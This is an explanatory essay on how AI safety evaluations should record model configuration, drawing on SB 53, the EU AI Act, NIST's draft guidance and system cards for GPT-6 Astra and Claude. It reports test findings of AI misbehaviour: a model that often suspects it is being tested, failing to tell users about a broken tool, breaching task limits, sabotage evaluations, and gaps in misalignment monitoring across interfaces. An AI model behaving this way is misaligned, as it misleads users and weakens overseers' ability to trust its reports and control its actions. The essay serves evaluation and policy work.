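SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to include number formats, sampling settings or serving software.

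These larger developers decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, and explain their method in a published safety framework. A developer could therefore commit to retesting after every change of number format, or exclude such changes from its definition. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This prohibition might apply to a developer that presented results from a full-precision model as evidence about a quantised one, but only if the difference between the two models affected the risk.

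NIST, the American standards agency, has drafted guidance called AI 800-2 on automated benchmark tests of language models. It took comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, referred evaluators to AI 800-2 for more on scaffolding and on configuring sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run.

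| Text | What it names | General duty that could cover number format and sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | hardware and software versions | consistent accuracy and robustness |
| AI Act, Article 55 | adversarial testing | state-of-the-art evaluation |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | tools, scaffolding, model versions | match the expected context of use |
| SB 53 | new and substantially modified models | no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
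| NIST AI 800-2 draft (voluntary) | scaffolding, sandbox configuration | none, because it imposes no duties |

### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

The rules leave much unspecified, so developers choose how much of the configuration to report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes many differences between the tested and released versions.

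| Test | Version tested | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | model without the safeguards around it | to measure the model's own behaviour |
| Deceiving users | model without the standard instructions against deception | to measure baseline behaviour |
| Designing biological agents | ordinary version and one trained not to refuse | refusals can hide ability |
| Sabotage, tested by Apollo Research | near-final version | described as representative |

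The first three differences probably make the tests harsher than normal use, and the card explains them. For the last, no measurement supports the claim that the tested model was representative, much like claim G5.6 in AMLAS. Small changes late in training may well have made no difference to Apollo's results, but readers have no figures to check this.

In one group of tests, OpenAI counted unintended outcomes in simulated office work. It ran the models both with and without a safeguard that users have by default. The safeguard is a policy on when the model should ask for approval, for instance before a purchase.

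| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy (the default) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The older model's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Astra did better either way, but someone who saw only the first row would overestimate how much users gain from switching models. Reporting both rows solves this problem without anyone having to decide which configuration is right.

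The company also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, using its Codex product's software and instructions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Replaying past tasks is closer to real use than an artificial test, but Astra's reasoning still suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but several models had produced that traffic, so the figures aren't directly comparable. When the company removed every task in which either model showed such suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

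For these tests, the card usually gives the reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works before it answers, but it never gives the number format or sampling temperature. A reader therefore can't tell whether the tested models used the same arithmetic as the public service. They may have, and one sentence in the card would have been enough to confirm it.

Two corrections show why the details of a test matter. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because the original test was misconfigured. The correction doesn't identify the faulty setting or include the old scores, so readers can't judge how much the error mattered. In a separate test, Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public release's protections. The company had Astra attack the public release, which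 took another 12 hours. This retest resolved the mismatch, which was in the target rather than the model.

On 29 September, the company launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the same, but it now had a time budget and worked through long sequences of tasks. When the company reran some of its alignment tests with different time budgets, Astra failed to tell the user about a broken search tool in 2.5% to 3.3% of cases, up from 1.6% at maximum reasoning effort without a time budget. In a new test, moderate breaches of a task's limits occurred in 8.6% of runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten, an increase that a test with a single short task couldn't have shown.

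A user's protection also depends on how they reach the model. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour in most of its services but not in its Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. OpenAI monitors some requests through another interface but can't pause them automatically. The name "GPT-6 Astra" therefore covers several deployed configurations, even on OpenAI's own servers.

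Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two names for one model. Fable is the version for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The separate names help readers see which evidence applies. For example, if Mythos solves a dangerous problem in a test, that shows what the underlying model can do, but not whether Fable would refuse to solve it.

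### How one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

The largest published effect of configuration on Astra came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test, rather than from rounding or sampling. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

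| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level and comes from context management, not number formats. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

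The effect was already known from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. ChatGPT and Codex use both settings, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators use them too.

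OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound if the aim is to learn what customers can do with the model. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels.

The choice could determine whether a safety duty applies. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, Astra would need them based on its Provider Adapter result but not its Standard result. The Provider Adapter would better fit the Code's commitment to match the expected context of use, since its settings resemble those in OpenAI's products. A rule that specified only precision and temperature would not address the difference between the two setups.

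### Should a rule name the settings?

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and proposes that rules require evaluations to name the deployed configuration. He considers this a small request that takes few resources to meet. He also wants evaluations to include open-ended writing in several languages, where his own tests found stereotypes. But he opposes requiring any particular remedy, because one that works for some model families may do nothing for others.

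His first proposal is the easiest to defend because a developer already knows which file and settings it tested and can record them with little effort. But a precision label can be too vague, as "2-bit" was for Ferrara's own files, so a rule would have to require more than that.

There is also a reasonable case for general wording, because companies can change serving software every week and a law takes years to amend. A rule written in 2024 might have required developers to report the temperature, which customers can't set on Claude Opus 4.7, or to test at 16 bits, the wrong format for the expert layers in gpt-oss. Companies may also want to keep some settings secret, because a competitor could use them to estimate what the service costs to run.

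General wording lets a company that reads "appropriate" or "material" narrowly save money on testing, while a more cautious competitor pays for tests that the rule may not require. Regulators would then have to settle the meaning case by case, perhaps after something had gone wrong.

The objection about secrecy is easier to answer than the one about frequent changes. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify what they removed, and the Code has developers send the full Model Report to the AI Office, not to the public. A company could use either route to disclose its number formats without revealing them to competitors. Frequent changes are harder to address because an accurate record of an earlier configuration doesn't show how the model behaves in the current one.

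### Disclosure, retests and worst-case tests

Disclosure works best when someone can act on it. A hospital that learns its supplier tested a model at 16 bits but serves it at 4 bits can ask for another test. An ordinary user probably can't, so a rule that relied on disclosure alone would protect some customers much better than others.

A retest trigger deals with change directly. Suppose a service changes its configuration every week, and the developer compares each new version with the fully tested one on a set of harmful prompts. With 18% churn and a permitted rise of 3 points, the formula from the section on 4-bit models gives 1,240 prompts. A harmless change would still fail one time in five, which means about ten false alarms a year. Reducing that to about one a year takes

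*n* = 0.18 × ((1.645 + 2.054) / 0.03)² ≈ 2,740

prompts for each change. Over a year, that is about 142,000 replies from the new versions, compared with nearly 1.6 million if the developer repeated a 30,000-reply evaluation every week.

The smaller test can detect a rise of several points but not a new failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. To catch failures that rare, the developer would still need to repeat the full evaluation from time to time, and the Code's six-monthly update would be a sensible time to do so.

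Worst-case testing could reduce the number of retests, because if a model is safe enough with its outer safeguards switched off, later changes to those safeguards don't undermine the result. The Code applies this idea by requiring signatories to give some outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures. The developer still has to find the worst case, which can differ from test to test. In OpenAI's biology tests, the version trained not to refuse scored higher than ordinary Astra at predicting which cells a virus could enter (0.45 against 0.42), but lower at predicting the effects of protein mutations (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI compared the more worrying result with its threshold each time, which is sensible when nobody can predict which version will do better.

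Testing a model with its safeguards switched off doesn't account for faults in the serving system either. The bug that dropped Claude's most probable token could have made replies worse than any seen in tests of the model without the bug. A developer that relies on worst-case tests also has to check that the service still matches the model it tested.

A rule could combine the three methods without fixing a list of settings:

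"For each safety evaluation, the provider must record every setting that can change a reply, including the weights file, number formats, sampling settings, serving software, context management and safeguards. It must state each difference from the released service and justify it with a measurement or a reason why the test is at least as demanding. Before changing a recorded setting for more than 1% of users, it must run the agreed screening test, and repeat the full evaluation if the new version fails. The provider must give the regulator the full record and publish a version without trade secrets."

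The word "including" keeps the list open, so the rule would cover new kinds of setting without an amendment, and a provider couldn't leave out number formats on the grounds that the rule doesn't list them. The 1% allowance lets engineers try a change on a small group before they pay for the test, but on a service with 100 million users that group could contain a million people. The regulator could remove the allowance for the most dangerous requests.
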